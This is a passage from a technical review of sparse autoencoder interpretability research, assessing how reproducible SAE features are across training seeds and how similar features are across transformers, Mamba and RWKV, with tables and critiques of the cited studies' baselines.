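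The Hungarian algorithm paired the features one to one so that their average cosine similarity was as high as possible, first using the decoder vectors and then using the encoder weights. A feature counted as found in both SAEs only if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time, and 42% of features met this test. Taking each feature's nearest neighbour instead gave almost the same share, so the strict pairing rule does not explain the low figure. Chance matches are not a concern either, because random directions in a space this large have cosines far below 0.7.

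In a larger test, using SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the share of features that matched across seeds fell to 30%. Training more SAEs produced matches for more features, but only slowly. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features have clear meanings. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The algorithm had to pair it with a feature in the other SAE, and that feature responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might have concluded that Pythia has no feature for these abbreviations.

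This limits what comparing separate dictionaries can show. If two models represented exactly the same things, but each SAE recovered them as unreliably as these did, about 42% of features would match under the same matching rule. The other 58% would look like differences between the models.

### What raises or lowers agreement

Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between SAEs with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features per token. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the difference on a larger scale. In their main experiment they trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and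 unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. They then repeated the measurement with other types of SAE, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
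| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The L1 SAE has almost no unstable features, but it reconstructs the activations least well. JumpReLU matches the best TopK reconstruction with a third as many unstable features, so this trade-off explains only part of the difference in stability.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the opposite ranking. Among several types of SAE trained on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, TopK and its batch version agreed best across seeds, with TopK scoring 0.80. This score is the average cosine between paired features, so it doesn't mean that 80% of features recurred. For example, 75% could have matched perfectly and the other 25% at 0.2.

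Their agreement is still much higher than Paulo and Belrose's, with about 83% of their pairs having a cosine similarity above 0.58. However, their dictionaries were half the size, and for each type of SAE they picked the training settings that gave the most agreement. Their L1 SAE also had many features that rarely fired, which lowered its average agreement. The ranking of SAE types therefore seems to depend on tuning, so researchers can't assume that an SAE is reproducible because of its type.

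Other settings have more consistent effects. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls with larger dictionaries and rises with longer training. Allowing more active features per token also reduces agreement, as the TopK rows above show, and can nearly eliminate it. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m at each of three settings. With 64 active features per token, 64% of features recurred in both other runs, compared with 56% at 128 and 3% at 256. At 256, most of the dictionary had almost stopped firing, and the description was hardly sparse, since the model's residual stream has only 512 dimensions.

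Rare features recur least. In the TopK dictionaries of Song and colleagues, features that fired at most about twice per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with the features they were matched with, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent features. A rare feature that appears in only one architecture is therefore weak evidence that the architectures differ.

Features also depend on the training text. In GPT-2 small, SAEs trained on web pages matched SAEs trained on simple children's stories less well than SAEs that differed only in seed matched each other. This is expected, since an SAE can't learn a feature for something its training text never contains. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all used the same text in the same order for every seed, which Lim and colleagues think made the features easier to match. SAEs trained on different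 samples of text would probably agree less than these studies found.

Reusing a seed can make agreement look better than it is. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma collection started from the same seed, and they suspect that this explains another group's success in matching features between layers. Archetypal SAEs tie features to the data to make them more stable, but *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes their apparent stability to a shared initialization.

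### Does low agreement mean that features are not real?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides "a pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of the features that the model truly uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) supports this by showing that an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder vectors often broke them down into combinations of simpler features, so the original features were not basic units.

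A more optimistic reading is that the model contains more features than any dictionary can hold, and each training run finds a different sample of them. The Supreme Court feature fits this reading, as does another of Leask's results, that adding some features from a larger SAE to a smaller one improves the smaller one, which means it had missed something.

Using synthetic data whose true features they knew, Song and colleagues showed that SAEs can agree poorly with each other even when the data have real features. An SAE with room for 160 features recovered 80 true features well, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 to the truth. Two such SAEs had an average similarity of only 0.77 to each other, because several different learned features could represent the same true feature and different runs learned different ones. With room for 80 features and 800 true features in the data, the averages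 were 0.75 to the truth and 0.60 between SAEs. But this experiment assumes that the data consist of separate features, which is disputed for language models.

One theorem gives conditions under which two sparse dictionaries that perfectly reconstruct the same data must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their features. It offers little reassurance in practice, because SAEs do not reconstruct activations perfectly and the theorem's guarantee uses a set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples for $n$ features with $k$ active at a time. For 16,384 features with 64 active, that number has more than 300 digits.

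The GPT-2 results don't fit the simplest version of the sampling idea, in which every run draws its features at random from one large pool, with equal chances. A feature reappeared in 75% of the other runs on average. With equal chances, nearly every feature would therefore reappear in about 71 of the 95 other runs, give or take a dozen, and hardly any would reach 91, the threshold for a stable feature. In fact, 52% of features reached that threshold, and about 10% reappeared in four runs or fewer. Sampling could still be part of the explanation, but only if some features are almost certain to be found and others almost certain to be missed.

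Gerasimov and colleagues propose another explanation for the missed features. Suppose some of the model's activations spread over a plane with no preferred direction. An SAE can cover the plane with three decoder vectors 120 degrees apart, since any point in it is a sum of positive amounts of at most two of them. A second SAE could use the same three vectors rotated by 60 degrees. Each vector would then be 60 degrees from its nearest counterparts, a cosine of 0.5, so none of the features would match at the 0.7 threshold. Both SAEs would have found the same plane, but their individual features would depend on the seed.

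Their evidence is that unstable features occupy fewer dimensions than stable ones, and that the main directions of the unstable features in one run also account well for the unstable features in another. They also built synthetic data with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, and the confined ones in about a quarter of runs. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but they acknowledge it doesn't show that the mechanism produces all the unstable features in real models.

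Unstable features seem to matter less to the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of removing each kind, they removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features fire less than half as often. Removing the stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. Automatically generated descriptions of unstable features often mention fragments of words, while those of stable features more often mention phrases or broader meanings.

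Stable features do not seem to be products of the SAE alone. As a further control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and most of the stable features disappeared. Many of the remaining features still scored highly for interpretability. A plausible description is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned, and recurrence across seeds is better evidence.

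On balance, low agreement means that a feature from a single run may be arbitrary, but it doesn't show that SAE features in general are. Most comparisons between architectures would be more convincing if they trained several SAEs on each model and kept the features that recur. Lim and colleagues offer an approximation that needs only one SAE. Their classifier uses six measurements of each feature and ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time. The most useful measurement is how close a feature's decoder vector is to its ten nearest neighbours. To their surprise, features with closer neighbours were more stable. The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models and, less well, on GPT-2 small, but all of these are transformers.

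### Models that differ only in their seed

Before SAEs were common, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared individual neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. The study ran 100 million tokens through all five and found each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other models. It then subtracted a baseline, the highest correlation with random mixtures of neurons, to check whether the match was specific to individual neurons. In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) had an average correlation more than 0.5 above this baseline. Across the models studied, the share ranged from 1% to 5%, with GPT-2 small at the upper end.

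The few universal neurons mostly had clear meanings. For example, 18 of the 26 letters each had a neuron that responded to that letter and to words beginning with it. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), reports that switching off universal neurons changes the model's predictions much more than switching off other neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues took the low percentage as further evidence that neurons are the wrong unit for most purposes, rather than as refuting universality across models with identical architectures. They suggested repeating the experiment with SAE features.

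There is less evidence on how much features differ between models with the same architecture. Bricken and colleagues matched SAE features between two small one-layer transformers with different seeds, and Wang and colleagues computed a seed baseline for Pythia to put their Mamba results in context. Any such baseline includes randomness from training both the models and the SAEs. Comparisons between architectures include the same two sources of randomness, so this is the right baseline for them.

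### Transformers of different sizes and generations

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) made a wider comparison. Its main pairs were Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m, Gemma 1 2B with Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B, and an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B. The models in each pair had to share a tokenizer, so they all come from the same developer's model family.

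The study first matched each feature in one model to the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most strongly. It then discarded pairs that responded mainly to spaces, punctuation or padding, pairs whose five strongest tokens had no keyword in common, and pairs in which several features shared a partner. Typically about 20% of pairs survived, but only 7% did for Llama. The matching used between 10,000 and 30,000 tokens of text, so a feature that fires once in 10,000 tokens would have fired about three times at most, which is very little data for estimating a correlation.

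Next they asked whether the surviving features were arranged the same way in both models. One of their scores, representational similarity analysis (RSA), measures the distance between every pair of features within each model and compares the order of those distances across the two models. Suppose that in one model the features for Monday and Tuesday are 1 apart, Tuesday and rain are 4 apart, and Monday and rain are 4.5 apart. If the same distances in the other model are 2, 6 and 7, the order is identical and RSA is 1. If they are 7, 6 and 2, the order is reversed and RSA is −1, even if all three features fire on the same tokens in both models.

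The other score, singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), first reduces each model's decoder vectors to their main directions of variation. It then finds combinations of those directions in one model that correlate with combinations in the other across all the paired features, and averages the correlations. SVCCA is more lenient because it ignores stretching as well as rotation.

The highest scores came from middle layers. Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA 0.195. When Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs, the scores fell to 0.009 and 0.0004. The first layers never scored significantly above random pairings. The Llama models, compared only at layer 25, reached an SVCCA of 0.3.

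They also scored groups of features related to a single topic. These are the SVCCA scores for layers 3 and 5 of the two Pythia models and layers 12 and 14 of the two Gemma 2B models, with the average for shuffled pairs in brackets:

| Topic | Pythia-70m and 160m | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.12) |
| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.17) |
| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.07) |
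| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.46 (0.06) |
| People and roles | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Nature | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.30 (0.11) |

Only the result for countries in Gemma, based on 21 features, was not statistically significant.

These scores are compatible with the low agreement that Paulo and Belrose found, because they measure something different. A high SVCCA means that the paired features are arranged similarly in the two models, but it covers only the pairs left after filtering, which removed 80% or more of them. Lan and colleagues also found sets of pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA of only 0.03, so features can fire on similar tokens and still be arranged quite differently.

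Their random pairings are also a weak baseline, because scoring above them shows only that the arrangements have something in common. A test of whether a new architecture changes the geometry should compare that architecture's scores with those of two transformers that differ only in seed, using the same filters and dictionaries of the same size.

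## How similar are the features of transformers, Mamba and RWKV?

Wang and colleagues found that the features of a small transformer, Pythia, match features in Mamba almost as well as they match those in a second Pythia trained from a different seed. The matches averaged 0.74 for Mamba and 0.76 for the second Pythia, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This is good evidence that most SAE features stay similar when the architecture changes, at least in small models. But the evidence is much better for simple features, such as those for single tokens, than for abstract ones.

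### What the study compared

Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M have the same tokenizer and residual stream width, and both were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Pythia has about 30 million more parameters because it uses separate embedding tables for input tokens and for predictions.

For each Pythia feature, Wang and colleagues first searched all of Mamba's layers for the best match, scored by MPPC. They then repeated the search in a second Pythia with different starting weights and a different order of training data. A third search used the original Pythia with a new set of SAEs, so only the SAE training differed.

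The October 2024 preprint used a collection of web pages called OpenWebText. Wang and colleagues switched to a broader collection, SlimPajama, for the version they published at a machine-learning conference in 2025, and kept OpenWebText as a check. The average scores were:

| Where the search looked for matches to Pythia's features | SlimPajama | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.681 | 0.74 |
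| A second Pythia | 0.725 | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia with new SAEs | 0.806 | 0.81 |

In the published version, Wang and colleagues also matched Pythia's features against a random baseline, an SAE with as many features as Mamba's and the same overall sparsity. From 16 repetitions, they estimated that its average score would exceed 0.196 less than 1% of the time. The random SAE doesn't reproduce each feature's firing rate, so this test is less strict than shifting the real features out of alignment. Even so, 0.68 is far enough above 0.196 that chance matches can't explain most of the similarity.

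### How much of the mismatch comes from architecture

On SlimPajama, retraining only the SAEs lowers the average correlation by 0.194, from a perfect 1 to 0.806. Changing the model's seed as well lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by a further 0.044. By this rough accounting, architecture accounts for about 14% of the total mismatch between Pythia and Mamba, and SAE training for about 61%. Correlations don't strictly add up like this, and the study had only one Mamba and one extra Pythia, so we don't know how much the 0.044 would vary between training runs. On OpenWebText, changing the architecture lowers the average by only about 0.02.

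For each Pythia feature, Wang and colleagues also subtracted the score of its best match in the second Pythia from the score of its best match in Mamba. The difference was smaller than 0.05 in either direction for more than 60% of features. It was between −0.23 and 0.07 for 90%, which leaves nearly 30,000 of Pythia's 294,912 features outside that range. The losses are therefore uneven. If the 60% average out to zero, the other 40% must lose an average of about 0.11 to produce the overall gap of 0.044.

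They conclude that the features with near-zero differences are present in both architectures. This is reasonable for a feature that scores 0.95 in both searches. But a feature that scores 0.15 in both also has a difference of zero, and it has no good match in either model. A small difference shows only that changing the architecture made the match no worse, not that Mamba has the feature.

Neurons matched much less well than SAE features. When Wang and colleagues compared Pythia's feed-forward neurons with their nearest equivalents in Mamba, the average score was 0.29. Fewer than 15% of neurons scored above 0.4, while more than 55% of SAE features scored above 0.7. The preprint describes the neuron result as almost no sign of similarity, which is a little too strong, because the random baseline for neurons was 0.08. The study also didn't compare neurons between the two Pythia models. Gurnee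 and colleagues found few universal neurons even across GPT-2 models that differed only in seed, so the neuron score might have been low even between models with the same architecture.

### Mamba's larger pool of candidates

The gap of 0.044 is probably too small, because Mamba's extra layers gave each Pythia feature twice as many candidates as the second Pythia did. Having more candidates raises the best score by chance. Information in the residual stream also often persists for several layers, so several SAEs may each learn their own version of the same feature. With 24 SAEs instead of 12, one is more likely to divide a concept the same way as Pythia's SAE.

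One of the study's robustness checks gives a rough idea of how large this advantage is. When Wang and colleagues doubled the size of every dictionary, the average match rose by 0.020 in Mamba and by 0.008 in the second Pythia. Doubling the dictionaries also changed the features being matched, so the check doesn't isolate the effect of having more candidates. But if Mamba's extra candidates add about 0.01 to 0.02 to its average match, the gap would be 0.05 or 0.06 in a fair comparison.

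The reverse search matched Mamba's features against Pythia's 294,912, the same number of candidates as in the seed baseline. The average similarity on SlimPajama was 0.74, compared with 0.68 in the original direction, so the high similarity between the two models doesn't depend on Mamba's larger pool of features.

The reverse search's higher score does not show that Mamba resembles Pythia more than a second Pythia does, even though the two Pythias scored only 0.71 and 0.72 in the two directions. The reverse search averages over a different set of features. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher score to Mamba's larger share of simple, early-layer features, which are easier to match. The right baseline would be a second Mamba trained from a different seed, which the study didn't have. A more direct check would be to repeat the original search using only every second Mamba layer.

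The reverse search is also one-way, so several Mamba features can share one Pythia feature. *Semantic Convergence* (2025), a comparison of SAE features across language models, includes a matching procedure that uses each feature only once. Under that rule, at least half of Mamba's features would have no partner, because Pythia's dictionaries contain half as many features. The average of 0.74 therefore shows that Pythia usually has a feature similar to a given Mamba feature, not that the two sets correspond one to one.

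### Matching features appear at the same relative depth

A Pythia feature usually had its best match at about the same relative depth in Mamba. Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24, so a feature from Pythia's layer 6 most often matched one from around Mamba's layer 12. The search could choose any Mamba layer, so the matches would not line up this way if they were unrelated to depth. Pythia's last layer was an exception. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because its residual stream is so different that the SAE there was of lower quality.

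The layers do not correspond exactly in proportion to depth near the start of the models. In the reverse search, the first seven Mamba layers matched mostly with the first three Pythia layers, whereas exact scaling would pair those three with six. The first five Mamba layers matched mostly with the first two Pythia layers. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that Mamba uses more of its layers for simple features.

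This result makes the overall similarity more convincing, because there is no reason to expect coincidental overlaps between unrelated features to follow the order of the layers. As a rule of thumb, anyone who can compare only one layer from each model can choose layers at the same relative depth, though some features will have their best match at a different depth.

### RWKV matches less well

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the recurrent model RWKV-169M. They ran searches in both directions for each pair of models:

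| Features from | Matched in | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Mamba | 0.68 |
| Mamba | Pythia | 0.74 |
| Pythia | RWKV | 0.61 |
| RWKV | Pythia | 0.49 |
| Mamba | RWKV | 0.71 |
| RWKV | Mamba | 0.55 |

RWKV-169M has 12 layers, like Pythia, so the search from Pythia to RWKV had no extra candidates. The average for RWKV is about 0.11 below the seed baseline, a much larger gap than Mamba's.

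Wang and colleagues warn in their preprint against concluding from RWKV's lower scores that it differs more from a transformer than Mamba does. They say that the lower scores might come from SAE training or some unknown factor. It would be surprising if Mamba were more similar to a transformer, because RWKV's separate feed-forward step makes it look more like one.

The table partly supports their caution. Mamba's features score above 0.7 in both of the other models, whereas RWKV's score 0.55 or less in both. We would expect this pattern if RWKV's SAEs learned many noisy features, because noisy features have no good match in any model. But we would also expect it if RWKV had many features that the other two models lack. Comparing two sets of SAEs trained on the same RWKV would help distinguish these explanations, because real features would appear in both sets more often than noisy ones, most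 of which would appear in only one.

The published version presents the RWKV results as further support for universality. The similarity is well above chance, but an average of 0.49 is much weaker support than 0.74. Until someone measures how reproducible RWKV's features are, we can't infer much from the results about how much its architecture matters.

### Simple features match best

The averages combine very different kinds of match. More than a quarter of Pythia's features on SlimPajama, and more than 30% on OpenWebText, matched a Mamba feature with a score above 0.95. Wang and colleagues found that most features in pairs scoring close to 1 were very simple, firing on one particular token, such as a punctuation mark, a digit, a letter or a common prefix.

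More complex features mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The correlation was 0.83 between two features for the phrase "more or less" and 0.68 between two for the word "in" when it indicates a place. In another pair, with a correlation of only 0.36, an automatic description of the Pythia feature was "specific kinds of intellectual works or parts of them", while the Mamba feature was about long words related to books, videos and events. Features with correlations below 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable, with no clear pattern in the text they fired on.

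To test this trend on more features, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to score their complexity. It saw ten short passages for each feature, chosen because the feature fired most strongly there, and used this scale:

| Score | Kind of feature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a single token | an opening bracket |
| 2 | one word, including other spellings or languages | mentions of "dog" |
| 3 | a phrase, category or sentence structure | website URLs |
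| 4 | a high-level structure | return statements in code |
| 5 | one theme across diverse contexts | feelings of togetherness |

Very few features received a complexity score of 5, so the analysis covers scores 1 to 4. Simpler features matched better in both Mamba and the second Pythia. Because this trend appears even when the architecture stays the same, the poorer matches for complex features do not by themselves suggest that Mamba represents complex things differently. When only the SAEs differed, the trend was weaker, and features with a score of 1 matched slightly less well than those with a score of 2.

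GPT-4o's scores agreed only loosely with those of human experts. Across 64 features, they explained 29% of the variation in the human scores (a correlation of about 0.54). A separate score for whether a feature had one clear meaning explained 17% across 32 features. Random scoring errors usually weaken a trend, so the relationship between simplicity and good matching is probably real, but its exact strength is uncertain. The boundary between complex and uninterpretable features is also unclear. One pair of features seems to appear twice, as an example of a complex concept in the main text, with a score of 0.30, and as an uninterpretable pair in the appendix, with a score of 0.16. One of the labels may be a mistake.

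Complexity may also be a proxy for rarity, because complex features may tend to be rare. Rare features are less reproducible, as Song and colleagues found at layer 8 of this same Pythia model. Wang and colleagues don't separate the effects of complexity and rarity.

The trend with depth has a similar problem. Scores fall steadily from Pythia's first three layers to its last three, which Wang and colleagues attribute to later features being more complex. This is plausible, but they break the scores down by layer only for matches in Mamba. Without the same breakdown for the second Pythia, we can't tell whether greater differences between the two architectures in later layers also contribute to the fall.

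### What an average of 0.74 says about abstract concepts

If 30% of the features score at least 0.95 and the overall average is 0.74, the remaining 70% can average at most 0.65. On SlimPajama, the same calculation gives at most 0.59 for the remaining three quarters. The abstract features are somewhere in this lower group, along with features for phrases and features with no clear meaning, so we can infer fairly little from these averages about the abstract features alone.

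The average also counts some simple features many times. Traces of the current token's own vector may last through many layers, so a feature for an opening bracket could appear in several of Pythia's 12 dictionaries and have a near-perfect match each time. An abstract concept that appears in two layers would count only twice. The average is taken over all SAE features, and could be quite different if each concept counted once.

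Wang and colleagues used only a random SAE as a baseline. An untrained model would also be a useful baseline, because SAEs find many single-token features even in a model with shuffled weights. Matching Pythia's features against those of a Mamba with random weights would show how many of the near-perfect matches depend on what Mamba learned.

Subtracting the seed baseline is meant to correct for the difficulty of matching abstract features. If an abstract feature scores 0.5 in both Mamba and the second Pythia, the low score reflects that difficulty, and the architecture has made no difference. This works well when both models have the concept, but a score around 0.5 can also come from a related concept.

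Suppose Pythia has a feature for legal argument that fires on 1% of tokens. Mamba has no such feature, only a broader one for legal text, which fires on 4% of tokens and always includes the legal arguments. Treating both features as simply on or off, their correlation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.96}{0.04 \times 0.99}} \approx 0.49$$

Now suppose the second Pythia does have a feature for legal argument, but it responds most strongly to different examples and correlates with the first Pythia's feature at 0.50. The two scores differ by only 0.01, so the first Pythia's feature would count among the 60% unaffected by the change of architecture, even though Mamba has no separate feature for legal argument.

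Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score can't distinguish features that are truly different from abstract features that share a theme, and that they therefore failed to identify any feature specific to one architecture. So their study isn't evidence that Mamba-only or transformer-only features don't exist. They expect crosscoders to have a related problem, because a crosscoder could mistake two versions of an abstract feature for two different features.

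A better test of abstract features would use labeled text. If features in both models activated on the same legal arguments and not on other legal text, their activation strengths on individual tokens wouldn't need to agree. But researchers would have to choose the concepts in advance, so the test would miss features nobody thought to look for, and finding those is one of the main attractions of SAEs.

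### Does the result hold in other settings and larger models?

The gap between Mamba and the second Pythia stayed small when Wang and colleagues changed the SAEs, the text or the size of the models:

| Setting | Match in Mamba | Match in a second Pythia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.044 |
| Half the L1 penalty | 0.673 | 0.717 | 0.044 |
| Twice the L1 penalty | 0.720 | 0.766 | 0.046 |
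| Dictionaries twice as large | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.032 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.037 |
| Computer code from GitHub | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.037 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.055 |

The average for matches in Mamba varies from 0.64 to 0.79 across settings, so a figure like 0.74 is not a fixed property of the two architectures and is informative only when compared with a baseline from the same setting. The gap between the average and its baseline is more stable, but Mamba has the advantage of extra layers in all these settings, except possibly the larger models, for which the paper gives few details.

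The experiment with 2.8-billion-parameter models is the best test of whether the result is limited to tiny models. Similarity was higher than in the smaller models, both between architectures and between transformers. The gap between those two comparisons was slightly larger too, but at both sizes the match in Mamba was about 94% as high as in the second Pythia. Wang and colleagues used an earlier release of the same model as the second Pythia. The two releases differ slightly in training settings as well as randomness, which may have lowered the baseline and made the gap look smaller than a change of seed alone would. They also didn't repeat the complexity analysis, so the higher average could come from better matches for abstract features or from a larger share of simple ones.

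This appears to be the largest comparison of transformer and Mamba features that uses SAEs. The shortage of ready-made SAEs for Mamba is one obstacle to such comparisons. Nagaraj and colleagues found no robust public ones, so they had to train their own for the middle of Mamba-130M. The transformer they compared it with already had one.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) studied larger recurrent models in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, but they compared raw residual stream activations rather than SAE features. They paired the transformer Pythia with Mamba at 1.4 billion parameters, and the transformer Falcon with FalconMamba at 7 billion.

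They took 10,000 tokens and found each token's ten nearest neighbours in each model, those whose activations pointed in the most similar directions. If seven of the ten were the same in both models, the overlap for that token was 0.7. Overlap was high between transformers and Mamba models at the same relative depth, which supports the layer correspondence that Wang and colleagues found with SAEs.

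Some of this overlap could come from the identity of the current token. If a word occurs 11 times in the sample, and each model places all 11 close together, every occurrence will have the same ten neighbours in both models. For a word that occurs 500 times, identity alone would give an overlap of only about 2%, so high overlap for common words must also come from context. Pythia's neighbourhoods already matched Mamba's after 5,000 training steps, about 4% of its training. This is consistent with much of the shared structure being simple enough to learn early, but doesn't prove it.

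Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also found that a single direction accounts for a disproportionate share of the variation in activations in the transformers, while Mamba models spread the variation much more evenly. In Jamba2, a hybrid of the two architectures, the dominant direction grew stronger after each attention layer and weaker over the Mamba layers that followed, which is good evidence that attention causes the difference.

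This difference in overall shape doesn't seem to affect which facts the activations contain. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained simple classifiers to read facts such as a person's occupation or a country's capital from the activations. The classifiers needed about the same number of dimensions in both architectures, and removing the directions with the most variation reduced their accuracy by similar amounts. The geometry of the two architectures was also much more similar for activations related to a single kind of fact than for general text. Together with the SAE results, this suggests that the architectures share many concepts and some local geometry, but that their activation spaces differ in overall shape.

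This evidence doesn't show how much features would differ between models trained on different data. Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same text, split into the same tokens. That helps isolate the effect of architecture, but models from different developers rarely share both. These differences can matter, as *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows in a study of how models represent numbers. Transformers, recurrent networks and even simple word embeddings all learned patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. A pattern that repeats every 10, for example, is shared by 3, 13 and 23. But only some of the models represented numbers in a way that let a linear classifier identify remainders, such as the last digit, which is the remainder after dividing by 10. Whether they did depended on the data, the optimizer and the tokenizer as well as the architecture.

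The final uncertainty is what the SAEs leave out. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that rare or subtle features missing from their dictionaries might differ more between the architectures. They don't report how much of each model's activity the SAEs reconstruct. If the SAEs capture the common, simple parts of both models and miss those specific to each, the models will look more alike than they are. Poor SAEs can also make the models look less alike, by adding noisy features that match nothing. The comparison leaves out the contents of Mamba's state, where Mamba differs most from a transformer.

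## Why do two 2026 studies of Mamba reach opposite conclusions?

Two 2026 papers report very different degrees of similarity between Mamba's features and a transformer's, apparently because they measure different things. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj et al., 2026) reports that 99.98% of Mamba's features align strongly with a transformer feature, based on when the features fire. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta et al., 2026) reports that only 5% of features are transferable between the two architectures, which seems to be a measure of what the features do. Neither paper gives a baseline for its figure, so neither figure is good evidence of how similar the architectures are.

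### How 99.98% of features came to count as aligned

Nagaraj and colleagues ran Mamba-130M and the smaller Pythia-70M on Wikipedia text and searched Pythia's 32,768 features for the best Jaccard match to each of Mamba's 12,288. They had expected to find what they call "Dark Matter", meaning Mamba features with no counterpart in the transformer, but nearly every feature landed in their top category:

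| Category | Best Jaccard similarity | Mamba features |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | above 0.35 | 12,285 |
| Grey Matter | 0.28 to 0.35 | 2 |
| Alien | below 0.25 | 1 |

They conclude that the concepts a model learns depend much more on the statistics of language than on architecture. They also expect interpretability methods developed for transformers to work well on Mamba.

However, they based the categories on the scores themselves, which ran only from 0.234 to 0.412. With a cut-off of 0.42, no features would have counted as aligned. Even the best-matched pair in the study, which scored 0.412, did not match very closely, because only one of the two features fired on 59% of the tokens where at least one did.

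The scores are also strangely similar to each other. The two models share a tokenizer, so their features for the same punctuation mark should score close to 1. Nagaraj and colleagues found no near-perfect matches of this kind, while Wang and colleagues found many, though they searched every layer.

There are no very low scores either, and 12,285 of the 12,288 features scored between 0.35 and 0.412. A rare Mamba feature with no counterpart should score near 0, and Paulo and Belrose found that many features lack a good match even between SAEs that differ only in random seed. A feature for commas and a feature for legal arguments are also unlikely to match equally well, so something unrelated to the features' meanings may be determining the scores.

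### Could unrelated features score this high?

One possibility is that many of the features fire on a large share of all tokens. Two unrelated features with the same firing rate $p$ have an expected Jaccard similarity of $p/(2-p)$. Solving for the firing rate that would produce a given score $J$ gives

$$p = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

If features in both dictionaries fired on 52% of tokens, unrelated pairs would score about $J = 0.35$. At 58%, they would score about $J = 0.41$. These scores are about as high as those of the pairs that Nagaraj and colleagues call aligned.

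A single Pythia feature that fired on every token would guarantee every Mamba feature a score at least as high as its own firing rate. The two features would overlap wherever the Mamba feature fires, and together they would cover every token in the text, so their Jaccard similarity would equal the Mamba feature's firing rate. Because the search keeps the best match, the Mamba feature's score could not be lower than that.

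Between these two cases, the more often the Pythia feature fires, the less often the Mamba feature has to:

| Firing rate of the Pythia feature | Mamba firing rate that gives 0.35 by chance | Mamba firing rate that gives 0.41 by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46% | 56% |
| 80% | 38% | 46% |
| 100% | 35% | 41% |

This would explain why there are no very high or very low scores, but nobody has shown that it happened. Nagaraj and colleagues describe the activations in both dictionaries as sparse, and if so, chance overlap can't explain the scores. For features that fire on 1% of tokens, a score of 0.35 would be about 70 times the level expected by chance and would indicate a real but partial match. But the paper doesn't report firing rates, how many features are active on a typical token, or how well the Mamba SAE reconstructs the activations.

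The check would be easy because the study already recorded whether each feature was on for every token, and a feature's firing rate is the share of tokens on which it was on. A stronger test would be to shift Pythia's records by several thousand tokens and repeat the whole search. If the best scores stayed around 0.35 to 0.41, the reported alignment would mostly reflect how often the features fire, whereas a drop to near zero would mean the alignment is real. Counting the different Pythia features among the best matches would also help, since an always-on feature would be matched with thousands of Mamba features.

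### What the three outliers show

Nagaraj and colleagues examined the three Mamba features that fell below their cut-off:

| Mamba feature | Best score | What it responds to, according to the study |
|---|---|---|
| 6888 | 0.34 | "External links" headings at the end of Wikipedia articles |
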